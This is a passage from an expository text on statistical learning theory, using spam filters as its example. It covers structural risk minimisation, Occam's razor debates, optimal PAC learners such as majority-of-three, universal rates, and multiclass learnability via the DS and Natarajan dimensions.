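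Sterkenburg traces this notion of learnability to Benedek and Itai (1988). For binary classification, a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is the union of a sequence of classes that each have finite VC dimension. SRM can learn any such union, which proves one direction. The proof of the other direction starts with a nonuniform learner and defines H_n as the set of hypotheses for which n examples are enough when ε and δ are both 0.1. Every hypothesis in the class belongs to some H_n. If H_n had infinite VC dimension, the no-free-lunch construction would give a distribution on which some member of H_n has zero error but the learner errs on at least 12.5 per cent of inputs with probability at least 1/7, which contradicts the definition of H_n.

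The class of all classifiers lacks even this weaker guarantee when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because no such sequence covers it. A still weaker property, universal consistency, lets the sample size depend on the distribution as well. The filter that memorises spam has this property if it follows the majority label for messages it has seen under both labels. There are only countably many possible e-mails, so a large enough sample contains nearly all the messages that a given distribution produces with any noticeable probability, although that sample could require more e-mails than anyone will ever receive.

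### A price for every bit

SRM can also treat each hypothesis as its own class. The penalty then depends only on the hypothesis's weight, which the user can base on the length of its description. Suppose the user writes every tree as a binary string, and no tree's string is the beginning of another's. A tree whose string has b bits gets the weight 2^(−b).

These weights add up to at most 1. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the result is the string for some tree. The chance of stopping at a particular string of b bits is 2^(−b), because no tree's string is the beginning of another's. These are the chances of different outcomes, so they cannot add up to more than 1.

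Hoeffding's inequality for a single tree, with 2^(−b) δ in place of δ, gives the penalty

> √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.0 points for a tree of 20 bits and 8.4 points for one of 200 bits. A simple code uses one bit at each point of the tree to show whether a question or a label comes next, ten bits to name the word in each question, and one bit for each label. A tree with s questions then takes 13s + 2 bits. Seven questions take 93 bits and fifteen take 197, so the penalties are 5.8 and 8.4 points. These are almost the same as the SRM penalties, which were equal for all trees of the same size.

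The user chooses the code, and this choice affects which trees get smaller penalties. Suppose the user has a favourite tree with fifteen questions. A new code could represent it by the single digit 0 and put a 1 in front of the old string of every other tree. The favourite's penalty would drop from 8.4 points to 1.5, and no other tree's penalty would rise by more than about a tenth of a point. Both codes give valid guarantees, but SRM may select a different tree under each code from the same data.

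The user must fix the code, like any list of hypotheses, before seeing the data, and so may not find a tree that fits the sample and then give it the one-digit string. Philosophers call a version of this trick the subfamily problem, which Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised in 1994 for a related method. Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee is about probabilities before sampling, and that nothing made it probable beforehand that this particular tree would fit.

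### Do the bounds favour simple explanations?

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. If two trees have the same training error, the description-length bound gives the one with the shorter description a smaller upper bound on its risk. But as the example of the two codes shows, the same tree can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, which is a problem for treating the bound as a proof of Occam's razor.

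An influential version of the argument is older than these examples. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth considered efficient algorithms that always find a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations. They proved that any such algorithm is a learner in Valiant's sense. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, give the precise requirement. If the target rule has a description of ℓ bits and the sample has m noiseless examples, the algorithm may return a consistent rule of up to

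> ℓ^c × m^α bits, with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

"Nearly shortest" is therefore a loose requirement. With ℓ = 100, c = 1 and α = 1/2, a million examples allow a description of 100,000 bits, a thousand times as long as necessary. At most about 2^100,001 rules have descriptions that short, so the bound for rules that make no training errors limits the risk to about 6.9 per cent. With 100 million examples, the limit falls to 0.7 per cent. The theorem requires α to be below 1 so that the description grows more slowly than the data, which rules out an algorithm that just lists the label of every example.

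Blumer and his three co-authors concluded that Occam's razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". But Judea Pearl, who had studied the same connection in 1978, called the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis" in a passage quoted by Sterkenburg, because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. A class of rules with short descriptions must be small, because there are few short descriptions, but a small class can also contain rules with long ones. If the user picks 1,000 fifteen-question trees at random before looking at any mail, the uniform gap is 2.3 points, the same as for the 1,000 single-word filters.

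The online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* applies Pearl's point to computer programs. The bound still holds for a set of long programs, or even a randomly selected set, as long as the set is small enough.

In the late 1990s, Pedro Domingos divided Occam's razor into two principles. The first is that simpler hypotheses are preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself, for instance because simple rules are easier to use. The second is that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to make fewer errors on new data. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second, because learning theory does not determine which small set of hypotheses to choose before seeing the data. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that for every problem on which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another on which it is less accurate.

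### The "Anti-Occam" algorithm

*PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, turns Pearl's remark into a theorem that parallels the original one. An Occam algorithm in effect searches only the C shortest hypotheses, where C depends on the target and the sample size. Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm instead searches the C most complex hypotheses for inputs of a given length. The proof depends only on how many hypotheses are searched, so the same sample size is enough. If the original theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, the new one would justify preferring complex ones.

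The proof also requires that at least one of the C hypotheses fits the sample. According to Herrmann, we cannot know that the target is among them, so both algorithms implicitly assume that the class contains enough hypotheses similar to the target.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis dispute this. An Occam algorithm may return descriptions of up to ℓ^c × m^α bits, which is never less than ℓ, so the target is always among the candidates and no assumption about similarity is needed. An algorithm that searches complex hypotheses lacks this guarantee. They also consider such an algorithm ill-defined, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions of increasing length, so there is no "most complex" rule to start from. The note on long programs questions this second objection and argues that Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on how the hypotheses are represented, as the original Occam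 algorithms do.

Description length has a lowest value but no highest one, so a search that starts with short descriptions and moves on to longer ones will eventually reach any target. This advantage does not depend on trying simple rules first. If all the trees are numbered in any order, however contrived, a search from number 1 upwards will also reach every tree. Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that other quantities with a lowest value could replace description length. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not show simpler rules to be more credible, and they defend Occam algorithms as a practical tool for users who know little about the target.

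Herrmann also remarked that the converse theorem, that learnability implies an Occam algorithm exists, would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990 for classes closed under exception lists, in which one can take any rule, change its output on finitely many listed inputs, and efficiently find a rule in the class that matches the result. The description length in their construction depended on δ, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) removes this dependence. Even where the converse holds, it shows only that an Occam algorithm exists, and other learners for the same class may be just as good or better.

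### A reason to keep the class small

Sterkenburg accepts the criticisms by Pearl and Domingos but thinks that learning theory supports a more modest version of Occam's razor, which concerns the simplicity of whole classes, measured by VC dimension instead of description length. Not everyone would call a low VC dimension simplicity. Vapnik took the razor to recommend the fewest adjustable parameters, and because the theory does not support that advice, he suggested discarding the razor.

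A user wants a method that comes close to the best filter consistent with their beliefs about spam. By the fundamental theorem, such a guarantee requires a class with finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a better guarantee for the same amount of data. The user therefore has a reason to choose the smallest class their beliefs allow. Someone who is confident that single words separate spam from legitimate mail should use the 1,000 single-word filters and leave out the seven-question trees.

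Taken to the extreme, this advice would lead to a class with one filter, which leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg replies that the user's beliefs must limit how far the class can shrink. If combinations of words may matter, the user must include filters that can detect them and accept a weaker guarantee. The argument does not show that the user's beliefs are true, so even the best filter in the class may be useless.

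Many users know too little to defend any small class. For them, Sterkenburg extends the argument to SRM, which can search a rich class but gives filters from larger subclasses a higher penalty, which they must offset by fitting the data better. This version faces a charge of circularity. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for factual assumptions about the domain. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues give his view some support. They compared SRM with ERM on a simple and a complex class, and obtained better bounds for SRM when the truth was simple and for ERM when it was complex.

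Sterkenburg answers that SRM can be a good bet even for someone who doesn't assume that the truth is simple. In the example with trees, ERM over the largest class guarantees an error of at most 40.1 per cent, while SRM guarantees at most 21.4 per cent because a tree with seven questions happens to do well. If only the trees with 63 questions had done well, SRM's guarantee would have been worse than ERM's by less than 0.1 percentage points. The possible gain is larger when there are more classes. For 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, Sterkenburg calculates that SRM's error bound for the 25th class is about half of ERM's bound for the whole collection.

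This is little help to a user for whom ERM's guarantee was already too weak. Sterkenburg therefore also relies on the certificate after training. If SRM returns a small tree with a low training error, the user has good reason to trust it. If it returns a small tree with a high training error, or a very large tree, the user learns that the chosen sequence of classes probably does not suit the problem.

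The argument is a reason to keep the classes with low penalties small, but it doesn't determine which filters belong in them. A sequence that begins with 1,000 randomly chosen trees of fifteen questions is the same kind of bet as one that begins with single-word filters. Most people would expect the single-word filters to do better on real mail because of what they know about spam.

Kevin Kelly's more basic objection is that Occam's razor should help scientists find the true theory, whereas these results concern only accurate prediction. Sterkenburg grants that the argument applies only where prediction is the goal. It can help someone choose a spam filter, but it was not meant to settle whether astronomers were right to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy.

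## Classes where other learners need fewer examples than ERM

ERM can learn a class H with finite VC dimension, but another method may reach the same risk with fewer examples. Many of these methods return a predictor outside H. Their guarantees still compare the result with the best predictor in H, so a poor choice of H remains a problem.

### Blocklists with exactly ten names

Suppose 2,010 people might write to a firm, and each filter in H blocks exactly ten of them. This class has VC dimension 10, because its filters can label any ten senders in every possible way, filling up the block list with other names where needed, but no filter blocks eleven. Ten of the senders are spammers, so the filter that blocks those ten is perfect. The spammers have stopped writing, and all mail comes from the other 2,000 senders, who write equally often.

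In a sample of 10,000 e-mails, about 13 of the 2,000 legitimate senders are missing by chance. ERM has to block ten senders who don't appear in the sample, and it can't tell from the data which missing senders are spammers and which are legitimate. With a probability of about 87 per cent, at least ten legitimate senders are missing, and ERM with an unlucky tie-breaking rule blocks ten of them, for a risk of 0.5 per cent. A better rule can reduce this risk, but any method that must return a member of H still blocks more than five legitimate senders when averaged over the possible sets of spammers, for a risk of about 0.28 per cent. A filter that blocks nobody would make no mistakes on this mail, but it isn't in H.

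Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a member of H, and improper if it may return something else.

Here d/n is 0.1 per cent, so the unlucky ERM's risk is five times d/n. With a million e-mails and 111,000 legitimate senders, the factor is nine. The risk is highest when the number of senders is roughly n/ln(n/d), which leaves about d of them unseen and gives a risk of about d ln(n/d)/n. Up to a constant factor, this matches ERM's guarantee for the realizable setting, which is (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n when solved for the risk. The lower bound for every learner is (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

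Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, remark that proofs of lower bounds routinely use classes of this kind.

### Why a vote does better

We can split the 10,000 e-mails into three equal parts, use ERM to choose a filter from each part, and block a sender only if at least two of the three filters do. Each filter alone is worse than before, because each part contains no e-mails from about 378 of the legitimate senders. But if each ERM picks its ten names at random from these missing senders, the lists rarely overlap, and the vote has an average risk of about 0.007 per cent. The combined filter usually blocks nobody, so it lies outside H.

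*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) builds on an argument by Hans Simon that shows why this works more generally. Suppose a classifier h has risk p, and ERM chooses another classifier g from m fresh examples. About pm of these examples fall where h is wrong. Since g labels all of them correctly, its error rate on that part of the inputs is at most about d ln(pm/d)/(pm). Multiplying by p bounds the probability that both are wrong by about d ln(pm/d)/m. If h also came from ERM, p is at most about d ln(m/d)/m, so the factor ln(pm/d) is at most roughly ln ln(m/d). For m/d = 1,000, this is 1.9, compared with a factor of 6.9 in the bound for a single ERM classifier.

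*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) removes the remaining factor from the average risk by grouping inputs according to how often ERM gets them wrong. Let group i contain the inputs on which ERM errs with probability between 1/2^i and twice that. If a group were too common, the training set would include many examples from it, and ERM would err on it less often. Group i can therefore make up at most a constant times i × 2^i × d/n of the distribution. Two independent classifiers both err on an input in this group with probability at most 4/4^i, so the group adds at most a constant times i/2^i × d/n to the risk of the vote. These contributions shrink fast enough that their sum is at most a constant times d/n. For a single classifier, the same calculation gives contributions that do not shrink from group to group.

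### From 1,500 voters to three

Hanneke's 2015 learner was the first to match the lower bound for every class with finite VC dimension. It sets aside a fixed fraction of the data, divides the rest into three parts, and calls itself three times, each time with the set-aside data and two of the three parts. Each call produces a group of classifiers that vote on the prediction, and each part is left out of the training data for one group. With n examples, the learner needs about n^0.79 classifiers, or about 1,500 for 10,000 e-mails.

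In 2023, Kasper Green Larsen proved that bagging, a much simpler method, is also optimal. Leo Breiman had introduced it in 1996 as a practical heuristic. Bagging draws samples from the training data with replacement, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In Larsen's proof, the number of these samples grows only like ln(n/δ).

Aden-Ali and colleagues conjectured that three classifiers are enough, each consistent with its own third of the data. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved this in June 2026. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most

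> 10^7 × (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For the blocklists and δ = 0.05, this limit falls below 100 per cent only after 130 million e-mails, so a user couldn't rely on it as a guarantee. Rawal had already found a longer proof when the pair explored alternatives with the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, and that work led to the short proof.

The three parts must not overlap. Simon proposed training one classifier on the first third of the data, another on the first two thirds, and another on all the data. Although this gives two of the classifiers more data, Aden-Ali and colleagues prove that on some classes the risk of their vote still has the factor ln ln(n/d). Overlapping data make the classifiers more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

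*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) proves the optimal rate in a different way, for a randomised vote of five classifiers. The proof bounds how much the learner's errors on a pool of examples reveal about which of those examples it trained on.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, classifies a new message without using ERM. It lists every way H can label the training messages and the new one together. It then pairs labellings that differ on a single message and selects one from each pair, so that no labelling is rejected more than d times. The new message gets its label from the selected member of the pair that matches the training labels. Since the new message is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1). However, some versions have a risk of about d/(δn) with probability δ,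 which for δ = 0.05 is twenty times d/n.

### When no filter is perfect

In the agnostic setting, ERM's worst-case excess risk of about √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) is already optimal up to a constant factor. The comparison changes when the best filter's risk, L*, is small. Hanneke and colleagues give the following bound on ERM's excess risk, up to a constant:

> √( L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

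The corresponding lower bound for every learner goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi:

> √( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

When L* is zero, these formulas reduce to the realizable ones. Otherwise, with enough data, the square-root terms dominate, and they differ by a factor of at most √ln(1/L*). This bound is only 1.8 if the best filter errs on 4 per cent of mail and 3.7 if it errs on one message in a million.

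Hanneke and colleagues prove that every proper learner loses this factor on some problems. They again use a class like the blocklists, but now none of the senders is a spammer. The best filter in H blocks the d senders who write least. A proper learner has to identify them by counting each sender's e-mails in the sample, and with many senders, some of these counts are low by chance.

The same paper contains the first learner that provably beats ERM in the agnostic setting. It looks for pairs of nearly optimal classifiers that often disagree. When two such classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the errors they share are rarer and the messages on which they agree are easier to classify. The learner repeats this search, then trains one classifier for the messages on which all pairs agree and another for the rest. This removes the factor √ln(1/L*) but leaves a factor of ln^5(n/d), about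 15,700 for n/d = 1,000, in the other term.

In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, closed the gap. Their learner extends the one-inclusion graph algorithm to labels that no member of H fits. It averages the resulting predictions over training samples of increasing size, up to two thirds of the data. It then runs ERM on the last third to choose the threshold at which the average counts as spam. The learner doesn't need to know L* or δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ its excess risk is at most

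> 2 × 10^8 × [ √( L*(d + ln(48/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(48/δ)) / n ].

The linear filters with ten features have d = 11. With δ = 0.05 and a best filter that errs on 4 per cent of mail, this guarantee drops below 100 per cent only with about 31 quadrillion e-mails. Even if a perfect filter exists, it takes 3.6 billion. The classical VC bound for ERM is already below 100 per cent with 10,000. The new theorem establishes how the best possible excess risk depends on n, d, δ and L*, but it gives no practical reason to replace ERM. The constant comes from the proof, and the method may do far better than its guarantee.

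Additional assumptions about the labels can change which learner is best. Under Tsybakov noise, for example, H contains the best possible classifier, and inputs whose label is close to a coin toss are rare. The best rate then lies between d/n and √(d/n), depending on how rare those inputs are. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) give a learner whose bound lacks the logarithm in ERM's bound. It divides the inputs into regions by noise level and limits the errors in each. This learner is proper, unlike the optimal learners for the realizable setting.

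In another case, the features fully determine the label but the true rule lies outside H. Ben-David and colleagues study this case for classes in which any two members disagree on at most K inputs. They combine ERM with memorisation of the training labels, which reduces the number of examples needed from about d/ε² to about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on δ. Memorisation helps because an input the learner has already seen will always have the same label. For the blocklists, K is 20, and at ε = 0.01 the second expression is about 80 times smaller than the first.

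### One distribution and a growing sample

The hard cases for ERM change with the sample size. The hard case for a sample of 10,000 e-mails had 2,000 legitimate senders, and the one for a sample of a million had 111,000, but the number of people who write to a real firm doesn't grow because someone collects more data. If there are still 2,000 legitimate senders when the sample doubles to 20,000, the sample has about a 91 per cent chance of including them all. When it does, the only senders ERM can still block are the ten spammers. The risk guaranteed for all distributions falls by less than half, but the actual risk falls almost to zero.

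Universal rates describe how fast the excess risk falls as the sample grows while the distribution stays fixed. A class has universal rate R(n) if, for each distribution, there are constants C and c such that the expected excess risk is at most C × R(cn) for every sample size n. PAC learning requires the same constants for all distributions.

*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) proves that ERM has only four possible universal rates in the realizable setting, assuming the worst rule for breaking ties. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) finds three in the agnostic setting. Bousquet and colleagues (2021) give the best rates any learner can achieve in the realizable setting, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) gives them for the agnostic setting. The table applies these results to five classes.

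| Class | ERM, realizable | Best learner, realizable | ERM, agnostic | Best learner, agnostic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 single-word filters | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on a whole number | 1/n | e^(−n) | faster than 1/√n | nearly e^(−n) |
| Block exactly one of infinitely many senders | (ln n)/n | e^(−n) | faster than 1/√n | nearly e^(−n) |
| Half-planes | (ln n)/n | 1/n | faster than 1/√n | faster than 1/√n |
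| Block at least half of one group of senders | arbitrarily slow | e^(−n) | arbitrarily slow | nearly e^(−n) |

"Faster than 1/√n" means that √n times the excess risk tends to zero for every distribution, but no specific faster rate holds for all distributions.

For the thresholds, suppose a filter marks messages with at least t links as spam, and no message is actually spam. The filter's risk then approaches zero as t grows, which counts as realizable here. In the worst case, ERM sets t just above the largest number of links in the sample. The next message has more links than all n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1), which explains the rate 1/n. A better learner lets everything through until a spam message appears in the sample. After that, only finitely many thresholds are possible, and the learner's expected risk falls exponentially.

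In the last row, the senders form groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each filter blocks at least half of one group. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. If nobody is a spammer, ERM can choose a group at least twice as large as the sample and block all its unseen members. Its risk depends on how much mail comes from large groups, and that share can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. The learner that waits for its first spam message makes no mistakes on this mail.

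ERM has an exponential rate exactly when the class is finite and an arbitrarily slow one exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. Among infinite classes with finite VC dimension, the rate (ln n)/n in the realizable setting requires an infinite sequence of ever larger sets of inputs. For each input in a set, some member of H must be wrong on that input, right on the rest of the set, and right on every input in the earlier sets. Half-planes meet this condition because a line can separate any single point on a circle from the others.

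How fast the best learner can improve depends on how H labels infinite trees of inputs. Suppose first that each node holds one input and has a branch for each label. If H allows the labels along every path of some such tree, no learner can achieve near-exponential rates in the agnostic setting. Now suppose that the first node holds one input, each node at the next level holds two, then three, and so on, with a branch for every way of labelling a node's inputs. If H allows the labels along every path of some tree of this kind, arbitrarily slow rates are unavoidable.

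When learning is "arbitrarily slow", the best learner's excess risk still goes to zero on every distribution, but no single rate of decrease holds for all of them. For example, 1/ln ln n falls so slowly that it is still 18 per cent after 10^100 examples, yet for some distribution the learner's excess risk will exceed it at infinitely many sample sizes. A user therefore can't tell in advance how much data to collect, and a long period without progress doesn't show that learning has stopped.

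Fast universal rates do not provide a sample size either. Suppose the two best single-word filters err on 4 and 4.01 per cent of mail and disagree on 5 per cent of it. ERM needs about 20 million e-mails to tell them apart reliably, and the exponential rate becomes visible only after that. Choosing the wrong filter raises the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, which is already within the margin allowed by the guarantee for finite lists.

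### Extra examples with correct labels

All these comparisons assume i.i.d. data. In practice, people often look at their data and then add examples, which may all be correctly labelled but are not independent of the rest. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an extreme version of this in the realizable setting. An adversary who knows the true rule looks at n i.i.d. examples, adds any others with their correct labels, and shuffles them all. The learner's risk is still its error rate on the original distribution.

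ERM keeps its guarantee of about d ln(n/d)/n, however many examples the adversary adds. A filter that makes no errors on the whole sample also makes none on the original n examples, so the usual bound applies to it. This reasoning works only if H contains a perfect filter. Otherwise, the adversary could add many copies of a message that the best filter gets wrong, and ERM might then choose a worse filter.

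The voting learners can lose their advantage if an adversary adds examples to the sample. Larsen and colleagues start from a class much like the blocklists and add a special legitimate message for every possible set of d senders. These messages never occur in normal mail. The adversary finds d legitimate senders who are missing from the sample and adds a few copies of the message for that set. A specially designed ERM trained on this message blocks exactly those senders. Most of the voters receive a copy, so the majority vote wrongly blocks them too. For the majority of three, six copies are enough, even in a sample of 10,000 e-mails. With a modified class, the proof also works for an ERM that chooses at random among the filters with no training errors.

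The one-inclusion graph algorithm does much worse. With as many added examples as original ones, its expected risk can be 25 per cent for a class with VC dimension 1, however large the sample. Its guarantee assumes that the new message is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 messages, and the added examples break that assumption. If the adversary must choose the extra examples without seeing the sample, the old bound of d/(n + 1) still holds.

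Larsen and colleagues suggest that ERM's robustness may be a clue to why minimising training loss works so well in practice. Their examples are too artificial to give this idea much support, because on every class they construct, a simple majority vote of all the filters in H makes no mistakes. It is still unknown whether some learner can achieve d/n for every class against an adversary who has seen the sample.

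## Problems that can be learned although ERM fails on them

In binary classification, other learners may need fewer examples than ERM, but ERM learns every class that any method can learn. ERM can fail on learnable problems when there are infinitely many labels, or when the loss measures something other than wrong labels. Some of these problems are learnable even though training error does not converge uniformly to risk, so two hypotheses can fit the sample equally well and have very different risks.

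### Labels that list a whole group of senders

Suppose some senders may be working together as a group, and a filter must label each of their messages with the group's full membership list and all other messages "legitimate". H contains one hypothesis for every group that is finite or includes all but finitely many senders. This includes the empty group, whose hypothesis labels all mail legitimate. Daniely and colleagues present this class in abstract form, with inputs in place of senders and subsets in place of groups.

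Suppose no group exists, so every message in a sample of 10,000 is legitimate. ERM may return any hypothesis whose group contains none of the senders in the sample, since every such hypothesis has zero training error. A good ERM returns the empty group, which is correct, while a bad ERM returns the group of everyone missing from the sample. If a million people write equally often, the sample misses about 99 per cent of them, and the bad ERM mislabels the same share of new mail. If there are infinitely many possible senders, then for every sample size some distribution spreads the mail across so many of them that the bad ERM mislabels nearly all of it, so the bad ERM doesn't learn the class.

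The good ERM returns a non-empty group only if that group's list appears as a label in the sample. If a group exists, one message from it reveals all its members, and the good ERM then makes no mistakes. If the sample contains no such message, the good ERM errs only on the group's mail. These errors matter only if that mail makes up at least a share ε of the total. In that case, the chance that n e-mails include none of it is at most (1 − ε)^n, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 e-mails, however many senders there are.

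If the labels were only "member" and "not a member", the same groups would form a class of infinite VC dimension, which no method can learn. The longer labels make the class learnable because seeing just one of them identifies the correct hypothesis. Uniform convergence still fails, because the bad ERM's hypothesis has zero training error and a risk near 100 per cent.

### Two dimensions instead of one

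Two generalisations of the VC dimension describe the difference between the good and the bad ERM. The Natarajan dimension, d_N, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can pick two different labels per input such that hypotheses in H produce every combination of these labels. The graph dimension, d_G, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which we can pick one reference label per input such that, for every subset, some hypothesis in H matches the reference labels on that subset and differs from them on every other input in the set. When there are only two possible labels, both dimensions equal the VC dimension.

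In the example, d_N is 1. Any two different labels for a sender include at least one membership list, and that list fixes every other sender's label, so a second sender's label cannot vary independently. But d_G equals the number of senders, because for any finite set of senders, some hypothesis differs from the reference label "legitimate" on exactly that set.

In the realizable setting, every learner needs at least about (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Daniely and colleagues prove that the worst ERM needs about (d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a factor of ln(1/ε), whenever d_N is at least 2. With k labels, d_G is at most 4.67 log₂(k) times d_N, which is about 73 times d_N for 50,000 labels. Every ERM therefore learns a class with finitely many labels and finite Natarajan dimension, although a bad ERM may need many times more data than a good one.

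Daniely and colleagues suggest, as a rough principle, that a good ERM can return only a few hypotheses for any given target. In the example, the good ERM can return only the correct group or the empty one. If no group exists, the bad ERM can return a different group for every sample. They show that an ERM that predicts only labels from its sample needs about d_N/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that the same bound holds for every ERM on classes where label names are interchangeable. They conjectured that every class has some ERM that achieves this bound.

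### What became of the conjecture

Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022) refuted the conjecture that finite Natarajan dimension guarantees multiclass learnability. In *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, they constructed a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that no method can learn. They also proved that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension, which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014, is finite.

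The DS dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which H produces a certain pattern. The pattern is a finite collection of labellings in which, for every labelling and every input, another labelling in the collection differs on that input alone. For two inputs and the labels 1, 2 and 3, the following six labellings are an example:

> (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (1,3)

The labelling (1,1) differs from (2,1) only on the first input and from (1,3) only on the second. Each of the other five labellings also has a partner that differs only on the first input and another that differs only on the second. For any choice of two labels per input, at least one of the four combinations is missing. A class that produces only these six labellings therefore has DS dimension 2 and Natarajan dimension 1. When there are only two labels, any set of labellings with such partners contains every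 possible labelling, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

Such a pattern makes learning hard. Suppose we draw the true labelling uniformly at random from the collection and show the learner all the labels but one. At least two equally likely labels remain possible for the last input, so any prediction is wrong with probability at least one half. This argument needs a finite collection, because a uniform draw from an infinite one is impossible. Brukhim and colleagues give an example of a learnable class that produces infinite collections of this kind on every set of inputs.

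Brukhim et al. learn classes with finite DS dimension without ERM, using an algorithm that first predicts a short list of labels for each input. ERM would not have worked in general, because Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had already found learnable classes on which every proper learner fails. ERM is proper, meaning that it always outputs a hypothesis from the class, so it fails on those classes however it breaks ties.

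The bound by Brukhim and colleagues grew with the DS dimension to the power 1.5. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, removed the excess. In the realizable setting,

> 9.64 × (d_DS + ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough, which matches the lower bound for every learner up to a constant. For a DS dimension of 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 13,000 examples. The constant is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful at ordinary sample sizes, unlike the one in the bound for the majority of three. The learner is a majority vote of one-inclusion graph predictors, each trained on a longer initial part of the sample.

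In the agnostic setting, both dimensions matter. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) established this, and with Pabbaraju's result the required number of examples is, apart from logarithms,

> d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For small ε the second term dominates, so the Natarajan dimension determines how much data high accuracy requires. In the proof in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), the DS dimension controls whether the correct label is among the candidates, and the Natarajan dimension controls how hard it is to choose among them.

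Since ERM does not learn every learnable class, one can ask whether an equally simple rule does. Asilis and colleagues proposed local regularisation, which gives every hypothesis a score that may depend on the new input. The learner then predicts with the lowest-scoring hypothesis among those that fit the sample. Hou (2026), in *Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability*, shows that some learnable class cannot be learned this way. Each input in Hou's example is a complete list of results from a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. Each hypothesis stands for a pair of players and returns the winner of their match. This class is easy to learn. The learner predicts the only name it has seen as a label until a second name appears, at which point it knows the pair. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 369 examples are enough.

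Local regularisation fails on this class because it ranks the pairs for each tournament before seeing any data. The sample can rule out pairs but cannot reorder the rest. If only Ann's name has appeared, the prediction is right only when the highest-ranked remaining pair is a match that Ann won. If Ann beat Bob, Bob beat Carl and Carl beat Ann, no ranking of these three matches puts every player's win ahead of that player's loss. With enough players, such cycles cause a constant error rate at arbitrarily large sample sizes. An ERM that breaks ties by a fixed ranking of all hypotheses is a special case of local regularisation, so it fails too.

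Unlimited sets of labels also arise in language modelling. If a model writes out its reasoning and any deviation counts as an error, every possible text is a separate label. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, studies texts that a fixed rule generates one token at a time. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed to learn whole texts is at most of the order (d_DS + ln(1/δ))/ε, regardless of their length, where d_DS is the DS dimension of the class of next-token rules.

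### Convex losses in many dimensions

ERM can fail even without infinitely many labels, as it does in stochastic convex optimisation. There, a hypothesis is a list w of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1. Each example z gives every w a loss f(w, z), and the risk of w is its expected loss on a fresh example. The loss must be convex in w, which means that its value at any point between two hypotheses is no higher than the straight line between their losses. It must also change by at most r when w moves by a distance r.

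Minimising the hinge loss of a linear filter, with suitable limits on the weights w and the features, is a problem of this kind. The problem is convex, so it avoids the computational obstacle that the 0/1 loss creates. ERM also generalises well for the hinge loss, whatever the number of features, because the loss depends on w only through a weighted sum of the features.

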